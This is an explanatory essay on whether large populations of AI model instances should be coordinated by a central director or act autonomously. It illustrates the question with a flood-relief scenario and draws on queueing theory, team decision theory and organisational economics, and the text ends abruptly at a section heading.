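# Central command or local autonomy in large populations of AI instances

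## One director or many who act on their own

Central command and local autonomy are two ways to organise many agents that work toward one goal. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as an officer, a robot or a running AI model. Under central command, a director, which can be a person or a machine, receives information, decides for the other agents and sends them orders. Under local autonomy, each agent decides for itself based on what it observes. Armies and firms too large for one person to oversee have always had to choose between these arrangements or mix them. Engineers faced the same choice when they began to build groups of robots. AI developers now face it too, because they can start hundreds or thousands of copies of one model and set them all to the same task.

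### What an instance is

A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own inputs and working memory. Its *context* is everything it has read, seen or written so far, including its instructions, messages from people and other instances, search results, and its own earlier reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes the model from an instance in the same way. It defines the model by its weights, and an instance as the model together with the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once.

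*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes the physical instance, the hardware running the model at a given time, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The two do not correspond one to one, since a provider may send one turn of a conversation to a data centre in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip may work on many conversations in parallel. The virtual instance is the relevant one for coordination because what an instance can act on depends on its context, wherever the hardware is.

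Copies share weights but not context because of how these models process text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every attention layer (the part of the network that brings in information from earlier in the text) computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. At a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with all the keys so far, and draws in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Engineers call the stored keys and values the KV cache. It is the instance's working memory in a fairly literal sense, and its contents depend on the text that went in. *CrossPool* (2026), a paper on running many models on shared hardware, describes how the weights stay in memory once a machine has loaded them, while the KV cache grows during each request and frees its space when the request ends.

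The cache is large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one request as

2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens in the context and b the number of bytes for each stored number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 such heads and keys of length 128. At two bytes per number that makes 320 kibibytes for each token, or about 40 gibibytes for a context of 128,000 tokens. The weights of the same model, at the same precision, come to about 140 gigabytes, and all the instances on a machine can use one set of them. Four full contexts already outweigh the weights. A thousand would take some 39 tebibytes, so by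 sheer volume most of what a large group of copies holds in memory is the part in which the copies can differ.

Li and colleagues explain that when several requests begin with the same text, the system can store the keys and values for that text once and use them for every request. Each request needs its own keys and values from the first token where the texts differ.

Two instances that start from the same text can still reason their way to different conclusions, because a model normally picks each next token partly at random. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. In one of their three settings, the model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. The researchers had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about one player, and after each passage asked it several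 times for the probability that this player was the werewolf. Across their settings, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which passage the instance had followed. Still, answers that followed one passage usually helped to predict answers that followed another. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the share may well be different in stronger ones.

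### Why anyone runs a thousand of them

A *population* is all the instances that work toward one goal. Its members may share weights, among other things. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) adds that several deployments can pursue one objective and hold the same preferences, and that one instance can end without the others ending.

Large populations of AI instances already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 instances of an Anthropic model that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 instances resolved that problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

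One reason to run many instances is speed, since they can work on separate parts of a job at the same time. Another is that each instance has limited context. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) puts the usual maximum at around a million tokens and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. If a job involves more material than one instance can hold, several instances have to divide it.

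The benefit of using many agents depends on the task. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects large gains only where a task splits into parts that need little shared context. It thinks most economically relevant tasks split this way, but considers the exact fraction an open problem. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical. He grants that extra agents get through many problems faster, but argues that on harder problems the benefit of each additional agent shrinks quickly and may vanish. The success on Navier–Stokes does not settle the matter, because one run with 10,000 instances cannot show how many the proof needed. Naam's doubt applies less where the work is spread over a wide area from the start and every place needs somebody to attend to it.

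### A flood relief operation

Suppose a river floods a large region where a relief agency has 1,000 depots, each run by one AI instance. The instance tracks the depot's stock, hears from its drivers, takes calls from nearby towns, and either decides where each truck goes or is told. Roads can close or reopen within hours as water covers a bridge or a crew clears a blocked route. Supplies are short, so if one town is sent the same delivery of drinking water twice, another town goes without.

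All 1,000 instances run on the same weights and begin with the same briefing, but by midday they have little else in common. The instance at one depot knows that the bridge is out because its driver had to turn back there. Another instance, sixty kilometres away, hasn't heard about the bridge and is about to promise a town on the far side that help is coming. The two have the same skills and purpose, and if they swapped contexts, each would do what the other is doing now, apart from some randomness in their reasoning.

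### Who knows, who decides, who acts

Someone who calls an organisation centralised may mean that its information is held in one place, that one party has the right to decide, or that one party carries out the decisions. These features often occur together and are easy to confuse, but a designer can choose each one independently.

In Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, one instance can lead a handful of others, and *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how to set up such a team. Each teammate is a separate instance with its own context window. It receives an opening message from the lead but none of the lead's earlier conversation. A shared list shows the tasks and whether each is pending, in progress or complete. The user can have the lead assign the tasks or let each teammate take the next free one. The list and the teammates are the same in both cases, and only who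 decides on the assignments changes. Where information is held can also change, because agents without access to the list coordinate by messages, and what each has found out stays in its own context until it sends it on. Work can also shift to the lead, which sometimes starts on a task when it should be waiting for a teammate to finish it. Anthropic advises users to tell the lead to wait.

Central command and local autonomy are therefore two of several possible combinations. In the relief operation, central command means that every depot reports its stock and roads to the director, who tells each depot what to load. Local autonomy means that each instance looks at its own stock and roads and sends its trucks where it thinks best. One arrangement in between is a shared map on which all the depots mark closed roads and planned deliveries. Once the information is pooled this way, the director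 can write orders for every depot, or each depot can make its own choice.

Anthropic has tried both arrangements on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the company's first proof, in which dozens of instances used a shared graph of unproved statements to decide what to attempt next. In the later run with 1,000 instances, Martin and colleagues again gave the team a shared store of information, this time a database, but told one instance to divide the work among the other 999. Both teams finished. The two runs differ in too many other ways to show which arrangement is better, but they do show that instances can share information with or without a director.

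### The dilemma

A good decision about a truck depends on both the current state of the roads near the depot and what the other depots are sending. The depot's own instance knows the state of the roads at once, but it learns what the other depots are sending late or never. A director knows what every depot is sending because it gave the orders, but it learns about the roads only when a report arrives, and the depot benefits only when an order comes back.

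Central command thus causes *delay*, the time between an event and the arrival of an order that takes account of it. It also causes *queues* whenever reports or requests reach the director faster than it can deal with them. And it creates a *single point of failure*, a part whose loss stops the whole system, because depots that only follow orders stop working when the director does. The drawback of local autonomy is *divergence*, in which agents with a common goal take actions that do not fit together. For example, two instances running separate depots learn that the same town has run out of water. Each makes a reasonable decision, given what it can see, to send its last truck there, and the next town along the river gets none.

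Even small teams of agents can have these costs. The guide to Claude Code teams, which recommends starting with three to five teammates, gives an example of each. A teammate may forget to mark a task as complete, which holds up the tasks that depend on it. All the teammates' permission requests go to the lead's session, where a person has to approve them. No teammate can take over as lead. If two teammates edit the same file, one overwrites the other's work.

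The dilemma is hard only when conditions change faster than reports and orders can travel and one agent's best action also depends on what the others do. Flood relief has both features. If the roads never changed, the director could work out one plan in the morning, and an hour's delay would do little harm. If each town could be reached from only one depot, no two depots could send water to the same town, and local autonomy would have almost no drawbacks.

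Having the depots consult one another first doesn't help much either. An instance that waits for replies before it loads a truck brings back the delay, and one that doesn't wait may send a second load. Asking every other depot would take 999 messages for a single decision, and at a thousand tokens each, the replies would fill almost all of a million-token context window.

Human organisations have long faced some version of this trade-off, but there is an argument that AI populations will not have to. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all the middle managers, so that everything flows "from a single coherent vision", and in which the copies exchange what they know with almost no miscommunication. He offers this as speculation and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right.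 The claim to test is that identical copies need not choose between following a director and using their own judgement. Because they share one set of weights and can pass on what they learn quickly and almost without loss, each could act at once on what it sees, and their actions would still fit together.

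## What central command costs: delay, queues and a single point of failure

A director can take account of how one depot's choice affects the others. It can keep two depots from sending water to the same town, and it can order a depot to give half its tents to a district that needs them more. An instance that sees only its own callers would have no reason to give up the tents. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that this work can't be divided up, because each decision depends on a comparison with all the others and so has to "pass through a single brain" (quoted in Van Zandt and Radner, 1996, *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*).

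A central director also reduces the number of messages needed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, count n links between a centre and n local units, compared with n(n − 1) if every unit deals with every other. For 1,000 depots, that is 1,000 links instead of 999,000, or 499,500 if each pair counts once. Many builders of AI teams have also chosen central direction. According to *InconLens* (2026), one of the most widely used designs has a central *orchestrator*, a language model instance that splits a task, assigns the parts to workers and tracks overall progress.

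### Orders that arrive too late

An order rests on a report, and conditions may change between the report and the order's arrival. Suppose that changes come at random, independently of one another, at an average rate r. The chance that none comes during a time t is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that an order is out of date when it arrives is therefore

1 − e^(−rt).

Suppose the roads around a depot change once every four hours on average, so r is 0.25 per hour. If the report, the decision and the order together take half an hour, 12% of orders arrive out of date. With a two-hour delay, 39% do.

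An out-of-date order can still be good, since the closed road may not be on the truck's route. But orders that coordinate several places, for which a director is most useful, go out of date faster because the rates of change at each place add up. If three depots are to form one convoy, the order depends on the roads around all three, and the chance of a change within half an hour is 31%.

Computers pass messages in a fraction of a second, but t also includes the time spent gathering information and thinking about it. Leading agent systems need 10 to 60 minutes per task in realistic settings such as operating a computer, according to *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). At the flood's rate of change, that delay alone would make 4% to 22% of orders out of date. *LAMaS* (2026) explains that the cost of running a team adds up over every call to a model, while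 the delay depends only on the longest chain of calls in which each has to wait for the one before. A thousand depots that report at the same moment therefore add a lot of cost but little delay. A director that reads the reports, asks one depot a further question and then thinks again makes the chain longer each time.

### Requests that wait in line

So far t has been the same however many depots there are. In practice it grows with their number, because the director has to get through everyone's requests. Suppose it takes 4 seconds over a decision on average and each instance asks for one decision an hour. The director can then make 900 decisions an hour. With 800 instances, the average time from request to decision is 36 seconds. The formula is

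W = S / (1 − λS),

where W is that average time, S the average time per decision and λ (lambda) the number of requests per second. The product λS is the load, meaning the share of the time that the director is busy. Here it is 8/9, so W is 4 divided by 1/9.

The formula follows from two relations. If a new request finds L others ahead of it on average, and each request takes S seconds to decide, then its average total time is W = S + SL. The average number of requests in the system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays, so L = λW. Substituting the second relation into the first gives the formula. In the example L is 8, so a request waits 32 seconds and then takes 4 seconds to decide.

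The average time to get a decision rises steeply as the load nears 1. It is 8 seconds with 450 instances and three minutes with 880. These figures assume that requests arrive at random and that some decisions take much longer than others. If every decision took exactly 4 seconds, the average with 800 instances would be 20 seconds. Bursts of requests lengthen the time further, and floods cause them because every depot near a collapsed bridge asks for new orders at once.

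A thousand instances are too many for this director. They send 1,000 requests an hour, but it can answer only 900, so the backlog grows by 100 every hour. After eight hours, a new request has 800 ahead of it and waits about 53 minutes. If each instance stops work until its answer comes, the queue stops growing, but only because idle instances send no requests. The director needs 4,000 seconds to serve all of them once, so each instance works for 3,600 of those seconds and waits for the other 400.

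Treating the director as a single server makes sense when each decision must take the previous one into account. A second copy could shorten the queue, but each copy would decide without the other's latest decisions in its context.

Queues also form at the computers that run the models. *INFRAMIND* (2026), a proposal for managing agent teams on shared machines, points out that more agents create more work competing for the same machines, and that waiting at one step leaves less time for all later steps. Its system can move a step from a busy model to a free one, which helps when computing power is short but not when every request needs the same director.

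### Why faster models may not help

Making the director alone ten times faster would cut its load with 800 instances from 89% to 9%. But the director and the workers often run on the same model, so a faster model speeds up both. Each worker then does an hour's work in six minutes and requests decisions ten times as often. λ is ten times larger and S is ten times smaller, so the load λS does not change.

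The average wait falls from 36 seconds to 3.6, but a worker could now do ten times as much per second, so it would lose as much work to the average wait as before. If 1,000 instances stop for answers, each would work for 360 seconds and wait for 40, so it would still spend a tenth of its time waiting.

Faster models help both central command and local autonomy respond to outside events such as a flood, because the water doesn't rise any faster when the models speed up. If the total delay falls from half an hour to three minutes, the share of orders that are out of date when they arrive drops from 12% to about 1%.

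How far the argument applies depends on where the requests come from. In flood relief, many requests come from events such as blocked roads. These events don't become more frequent when the instances think faster, so a faster model would shorten the queue. In software or mathematics, nearly every request comes from an instance's own work, so the argument applies almost in full.

### Directors under directors

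Large organisations usually deal with an overloaded director by adding levels. If each director has ten subordinates, 1,000 instances need 100 local directors, ten in the middle and one at the top, which makes 111 directors in three levels. If each director settles nine requests in ten and passes the tenth up, every director receives ten requests an hour and spends 40 seconds on them, so almost no request has to wait. Some large AI coding projects have arranged their planners in levels like this.

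The queue disappears because nine requests in ten go no further. If every request needed the top director, the director would still receive 1,000 an hour, each after passing through two other desks. A hierarchy therefore removes the queue by giving up some central command, since most decisions are no longer made with information about the whole region.

Combining information also takes time, however many directors there are. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner treated managers as processors that can each handle a limited amount of information. He judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* (1996), he illustrated the delay with addition. Suppose the agency wants to know how much drinking water its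 1,000 depots hold in total. One processor that adds two figures at a time needs 999 steps, or 67 minutes at 4 seconds each. With 500 processors, the first round reduces 1,000 figures to 500, the second reduces those to 250, and the tenth produces the total after 40 seconds. More processors can't make it faster, because a round can at best halve the number of figures. Radner called this the "iron law of delay". The time grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reports.

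The law adds little delay when depots are computing a total. A million depots would need twenty rounds, only twice as many as a thousand. But the law covers operations whose partial results can be combined in any grouping, as in a sum, and truck routes can't be combined that way. The best plans for the north and the south may both rely on the same convoy, so someone has to look at both regions together.

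Van Zandt and Radner showed that when new information keeps arriving, extra managers can be useless even if they cost nothing, because a director who is reading a subordinate's report is not reading anything newer. In their comparison, a manager may prefer today's newspaper to a subordinate's summary of the past five days. They give an example in which one manager should compute each decision alone for this reason. The example relies on particular assumptions about how conditions change. Where conditions change slowly, a good summary of many places can be worth more than current information about one.

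Summaries also lose detail. Suppose a local director reports 40 available trucks, 12 of which are on the wrong side of a closed bridge. The director above adds the 40 to nine other figures, and the top director sees a total of several hundred trucks and plans as if it could use them all. A longer report would include the bridge closure, but every level would have more to read and the queues would return.

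Central command also depends on honest reports, which people may not give. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a firm whose division managers favor their own divisions and may slant their reports. As the need to coordinate grows, the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Local decisions can therefore work better than central ones even when coordination is extremely important. AI instances that share one goal don't have this reason to slant their reports, so the problem may be smaller for them.

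### Losing the director, or following it into a mistake

A director can stop working, or it can keep working but give wrong orders. If a machine failure or a dropped connection stops it, the depots that depend on its orders stop too, but at least everyone notices. The usual precaution is a standby director, a second instance ready to take over.

A standby needs the director's context, or a recent record of it, as well as the same weights. Otherwise it has no information about which trucks are already on the road. A standby doesn't help if the depots have lost their connection. If it loses contact with a director that is still running, it may take over while the first one continues, so that depots get orders from both. The depots therefore need a rule, set in advance, for which director's orders to follow.

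A standby does little to guard against the director's errors. If the director misreads a report and believes that the bridge is open, a standby with the same weights and reports may well believe it too. The mistake also doesn't trigger a handover, because the director hasn't gone silent. Meanwhile, every depot that receives the mistaken order carries it out.

Suppose each depot's own instance makes a bad decision 1% of the time, independently of the rest, and a central director errs equally often but sends the same bad plan to every depot. On average, ten trucks in a thousand go to the wrong place under either arrangement. Under local autonomy, the number in each round is usually close to ten and rarely above twenty. Under central command, it is zero in 99 rounds out of 100 and a thousand in the other. An agency that can absorb ten wasted trips an hour may not survive a thousand at once.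 This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of local autonomy, because instances with the same weights may make the same mistake even without a director.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four small systems for research, coding, web browsing and document search, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They reviewed the failed tasks by hand and attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator's planning or assignment of work, and the rest to the workers. The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document search. The orchestrator often lost track of the task's progress, then repeated steps or stopped too early.

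The orchestrator's high share of the failures doesn't show whether a team without an orchestrator would have failed less. The orchestrator sometimes noticed a worker's mistake and planned around it, which is a benefit of having one. Zhu and colleagues note that this also puts more strain on the orchestrator and partly explains its high share. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current models will make fewer such mistakes.

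The strain on the orchestrator may be slower to disappear, because all the workers' reports end up in its context. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, acting as an orchestrator, chose the right step 25% of the time when it reasoned at length and 30% when it reasoned briefly, using about 69% fewer tokens. They think the long reasoning crowded out the workers' reports and the original instructions. This result comes from one older model on one set of tasks, but it suggests that an instance can be good at solving problems and still be a poor director.

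### Can a director know enough?

A faster, more reliable director would reduce all these problems, but the economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that even an ideal one could ever know enough to decide well. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. However, much useful knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and it is useful only if that person makes the decision or helps to make it.

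Hayek gave two reasons why a central board could not simply collect this knowledge. Economic problems arise only because things change, so whoever decides needs the knowledge quickly. A central board also receives statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, even though the difference may matter, as with the trucks behind the bridge. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

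Part of Hayek's argument does not apply to a relief agency. He was writing about people with their own aims, which a planner would also have to find out. The depots share one aim, so the remaining difficulty is getting local facts to the centre in time.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that machines can now send far more of these facts. They describe how, in the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters worked out when each shop should mix dough and which biscuits to bake. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. AI extends this to knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, by extracting it from records of their work. The reply is even stronger for AI workers, because what an instance has learned about its depot is already in its context as text, which a computer can copy word for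 word.

Sending the facts is not enough, though, since the director also has to take them in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this limit in a model of a firm with N local units, of which headquarters can process K. In the model, central ownership is certain to do better if

g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort is g, and a is the share of that value the manager could achieve without headquarters. With 1,000 units and a equal to one half, g has to be about 1.5 if headquarters can process all the units, and about 3 if it can process only 500. The model is about how ownership affects people's willingness to invest effort, so these thresholds don't apply directly to AI instances. But N/K, the ratio of units to the number headquarters can process, matters for them too, because a director can coordinate only the depots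 whose reports it can consider.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K a great deal, citing models that can take in 200,000 to a million tokens at once. Even a million tokens would hold only one round of thousand-token reports from the depots. Radner remarked in 1996 that sending memos had become much easier than processing them, and the same seems true here. The director could ask for shorter reports and follow up where it needs more, but each follow-up adds a round trip of delay.

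Even Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect much more centralisation overall, accept that some decisions would stay local in an economy run entirely by AI. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Good communications also make it easy for commanders to interfere in details.

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, that AI could also give local managers the knowledge that headquarters now has. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain, and so would need the chain less. A shared map of roads and deliveries would do the same for the depots.

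Hayek also thought that the man on the spot needs to know something about everyone else, and that he can learn it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing why. The agency could publish a number for each town that shows how badly it needs water. Each depot could then decide where to send its next truck without a report from anyone else. But every depot within reach of a town would see the same high number, and they couldn't tell from it which of them should send a truck.

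## What local autonomy costs: divergence among agents who share a goal

AI instances that run separate depots on their own may all send water to the same town, even if they share a goal, reason the same way and each make the best choice their information allows. Strict central command doesn't completely remove the problem. Radner (1989), in *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*, observed that in all but the smallest human organisations no one person has all the relevant information, so members keep some freedom even in organisations described as highly centralised.

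### Two instances and two sites

Suppose a flood wall has broken at one of two sites, A or B, and two crews can repair it only if both go to the right site. Each crew follows its own instance, which gets a reading of where the break is. Each reading is right 80% of the time, and the errors in the two readings are independent. Before the readings come in, the two sites are equally likely.

If each instance acts at once on its own reading, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and both send their crews to the wrong site 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases, the crews go to different sites, and the one that finds the break can't repair it alone.

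Now suppose the instances exchange readings before they move. The readings agree 68% of the time, and both crews then go to the site they indicate, which is correct in 64% of all cases. In the other 32%, the readings differ and cancel out, so the instances pick a site together and are right half the time. The success rate is 0.64 + 0.32/2, or 80%.

Both crews would do just as well by following a single reading, so the whole gain of 16 percentage points comes from never splitting up rather than from having more information. One instance could get the same gain by telling the other where to go.

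But the exchange takes time. If the need moves to the other site during the delay with probability p, the crews succeed when they chose the right site and the need stayed there, or chose the wrong site and the need moved to it:

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

This falls to 64% when p is 0.16/0.6, or about 0.27. Somewhat beyond that point, the instances do better to act at once and accept that they will sometimes split up. (If the need nearly always moved, they could pool their readings and then go to the other site.)

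If the need switches at random once every four hours on average, p reaches 0.27 after about an hour and a half. Two instances should pool their readings if they can do it in minutes, but they shouldn't wait until evening for a broken link to come back.

The more agents have to act together, the longer it is worth waiting. If the repair takes three crews, acting at once succeeds only 51% of the time, while a majority vote among the three readings succeeds 90% of the time. Pooling the readings is then better until p reaches about 0.48. If one crew were enough, acting at once would be better. Different actions count as divergence only when they are incompatible, and in this case they would not be. Two instances acting at once would succeed 96% of the time, since at least one of them would nearly always be right, and they would lose that advantage by going to the same site.

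### A rule that no member can improve

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out a general theory of such problems, which began with Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs, who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Let s be the state of the world, yᵢ what agent i observes, and dᵢ the rule that turns this observation into an action. All the agents share one payoff, u, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The best set of rules maximises

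E[u(s, d₁(y₁), …, dₙ(yₙ))],

where E stands for the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. A single decision-maker who saw everything could let each action depend on all the observations. In a team, the rule d₁ can use y₁ but not y₂, and this restriction is where the divergence comes from.

A team can look for good rules by improving one member's rule at a time until no change to a single member's rule helps. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, calls the result "person-by-person satisfactory". The best set of rules always has this property, since otherwise changing one member's rule would improve it. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that a set with this property is not always the best, so the search can stop before finding the best set.

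In the two-crew example, suppose earlier floods make site A more likely, with a probability of 70%. If both instances follow their own readings, they still succeed 64% of the time. Neither can improve on this by changing alone, because a crew sent to A against its instance's reading will often arrive without the other crew. But if both instances together switch to ignoring their readings and always choosing A, they succeed 70% of the time.

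An instance whose crew could do the repair alone would be right to follow a reading of B, because that reading makes B the more likely site, at 63%. The same choice can be wrong for an agent working in a team. A fixed plan that ignores useful local facts can therefore beat local autonomy, even when every agent is competent. Pooling the readings beats both, at 86%, if there is time.

Varaiya points out that if the payoff is smooth and concave, meaning roughly that a compromise between two sets of actions is never worse than the average of the two, every rule that no member can improve alone is also the best possible. This may be true of two depots deciding how much water to send to a town, if the harm grows with the square of the shortage or surplus. Radner showed that with harm of this form and bell-curve uncertainty, some best rules are linear, so that each agent's action changes in proportion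 to its reading (*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes the result). Choosing between sites A and B is different because a crew halfway between them helps nobody.

### When an action is also a message

In these examples, one agent's actions don't affect what another sees. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small problem in which they do. Linear rules are no longer the best ones there, even though the costs are quadratic and the uncertainty follows a bell curve.

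Picture a load somewhere on a line, which two agents want to bring to the point zero. It typically starts about 5 kilometres away, on either side. An early agent sees the exact position, X₀, and can move the load by an amount U₁ to X₁ = X₀ + U₁, but has to pay for the effort. A late agent can then move it any distance for free, but sees the new position only with an error N, typically of about 1 kilometre. It reads Y = X₁ + N and moves the load back by U₂, so that X₂ = X₁ − U₂ remains. As Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, write it, the agents want to minimise

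k²E[U₁²] + E[X₂²].

The first term is the early agent's effort, weighted by k², and the second is the remaining error. The usual test case sets k to 0.2, so the weight is 0.04.

The whole cost comes from the difference in what the two agents know. If the late agent knew what the early agent knows, the cost would be zero, because the early agent could do nothing and the late one could bring the load to zero. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) makes the same point for longer chains of agents.

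With linear rules, the lowest possible cost in the test case is 0.96, and two opposite plans achieve it. The early agent can move the load 96% of the way to zero, or it can move the load only 4% of the way and leave the rest to the late agent.

A stepped rule does much better, cutting the cost to about 0.40. The early agent moves the load to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The late agent can tell these two positions apart almost every time, so it knows exactly where the load is and can bring it to zero. A load that starts at 2 kilometres first moves away from zero because its position now serves as a message to the late agent, although the move looks like a mistake to anyone who expects each action to serve the goal directly. Rules with more steps do better still, and *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*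 (2025) quotes a cost of about 0.167 for one with seven slightly sloping steps.

Lu and Li proved exactly when linear rules are best. If the load typically starts 5 kilometres away, k must be at least about 1.98, which weights effort about a hundred times as heavily as in the test case, so the effort of signalling outweighs its benefit. If the typical starting distance is at most half the late agent's typical error, linear rules are best however heavily effort is weighted. In all other cases, the best rule for the early agent is non-linear and so irregular that no formula from a very broad family of well-behaved functions can describe it exactly.

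Agents with a radio may still benefit from signalling through their actions. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) shows that for any channel of limited capacity, there are cases in which such signalling beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Those cases are extreme, and AI instances that can send each other pages of text will usually gain little from encoding messages in truck movements. The problem matters more when the links are down. A depot whose drivers see a neighbour's trucks heading north can infer something about the neighbour's plans, and a neighbour that anticipates this may do well to choose the more visible road.

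### Planning for two observers

A team's designer could try to work out all these rules in advance. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; journal version 2002), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman showed how difficult this can be. They studied agents that act over a limited number of steps in a partly random world, and asked how hard it is to decide whether any plan reaches a given average payoff.

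For one agent with an incomplete view of the world, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory (memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size). For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Problems in this class can have solutions so long that writing one down takes exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for one agent. For a problem of size 10, that is roughly the difference between 2^10, which is 1,024, and 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

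A single agent can sum up everything it has seen as a set of probabilities for the current state of the world, then work out the best action for each such set separately. Two agents can't do this, because what one should do after a given reading depends on what the other would do after each reading it might have had, and vice versa. The planner therefore has to choose all of both agents' responses together.

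The proof turns this into a tiling game. Each agent sees the coordinates of one square on a grid and names a tile for it. The agents lose if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring squares and their tiles don't match. With ten binary digits for the row and ten for the column, the grid has just over a million squares. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of winning only if they have agreed beforehand on a tile for every square.

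Varaiya had already concluded from earlier results that a designer should use a team only where physical or institutional limits rule out a single decision-maker, because the best team rule takes much more computing to find. He also noted that other theorists expected decentralisation to reduce computing. Both can be right, because local autonomy lets agents act without waiting for a director during the operation but can make their rules much harder to work out beforehand.

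A worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary problems are this hard, or that a quickly found plan will be much worse than the best one. The difficulty depends heavily on the problem's structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it drops to NP-complete, which is still hard but far less so, if each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Depots with separate roads and towns come close to meeting these conditions. Agents that can share everything freely face the same problem as a single observer. Training can also produce workable conventions without an exact solution.

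### Four kinds of divergence

Agents can fail to act together for different reasons, which need different remedies.

- *Divergence of information*: the agents know different facts. One depot knows that the bridge is out and another is about to send a truck across it. Passing on the fact solves the problem if it arrives in time.
- *Divergence of plan*: the agents know the same facts but follow different plans, each of which would work if everyone followed it. Witsenhausen's two linear plans cost 0.96 each. If the early agent leaves the load to the late one, while the late one assumes that the load is already close to zero, the cost is about 21. They need an agreement on which plan to use.
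- *Divergence of interpretation*: the agents receive the same message and take it to mean different things. Told to "secure the bridge", one instance sends guards and another sends engineers. A more precise message helps, as does asking each agent to explain what it is about to do.
- *Divergence of goal*: the agents want different outcomes. Better communication alone may not help, because an agent can use what it learns to pursue its own aim.

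Agents can have the same information and still make conflicting plans, and it's easy to mistake this for a difference in information. If three depots know which towns need water and all send it to the same one, the agency may respond with a better map of the towns in need. But the depots lacked a rule for which of them should go, and a list that puts the nearest depot first would have been enough.

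Marschak and Radner's theory of information and plans assumes a common goal and, as Varaiya stresses, common probabilities, so it can't represent agents who draw different conclusions from the same evidence. AI instances sometimes do this, as in Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf experiment. Identical copies may interpret a message alike more often than people do, but for the same reason they may all send a truck to the same town.

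Shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal either. An instance that has been told to keep three towns supplied, and has spent all day answering their calls, might hold back trucks that another district needs more. An instance that didn't know about the other district might do the same. The agency can find out which explanation is right by telling the instance about the other district's need and seeing whether it releases the trucks.

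### Systems that seem to need both at once

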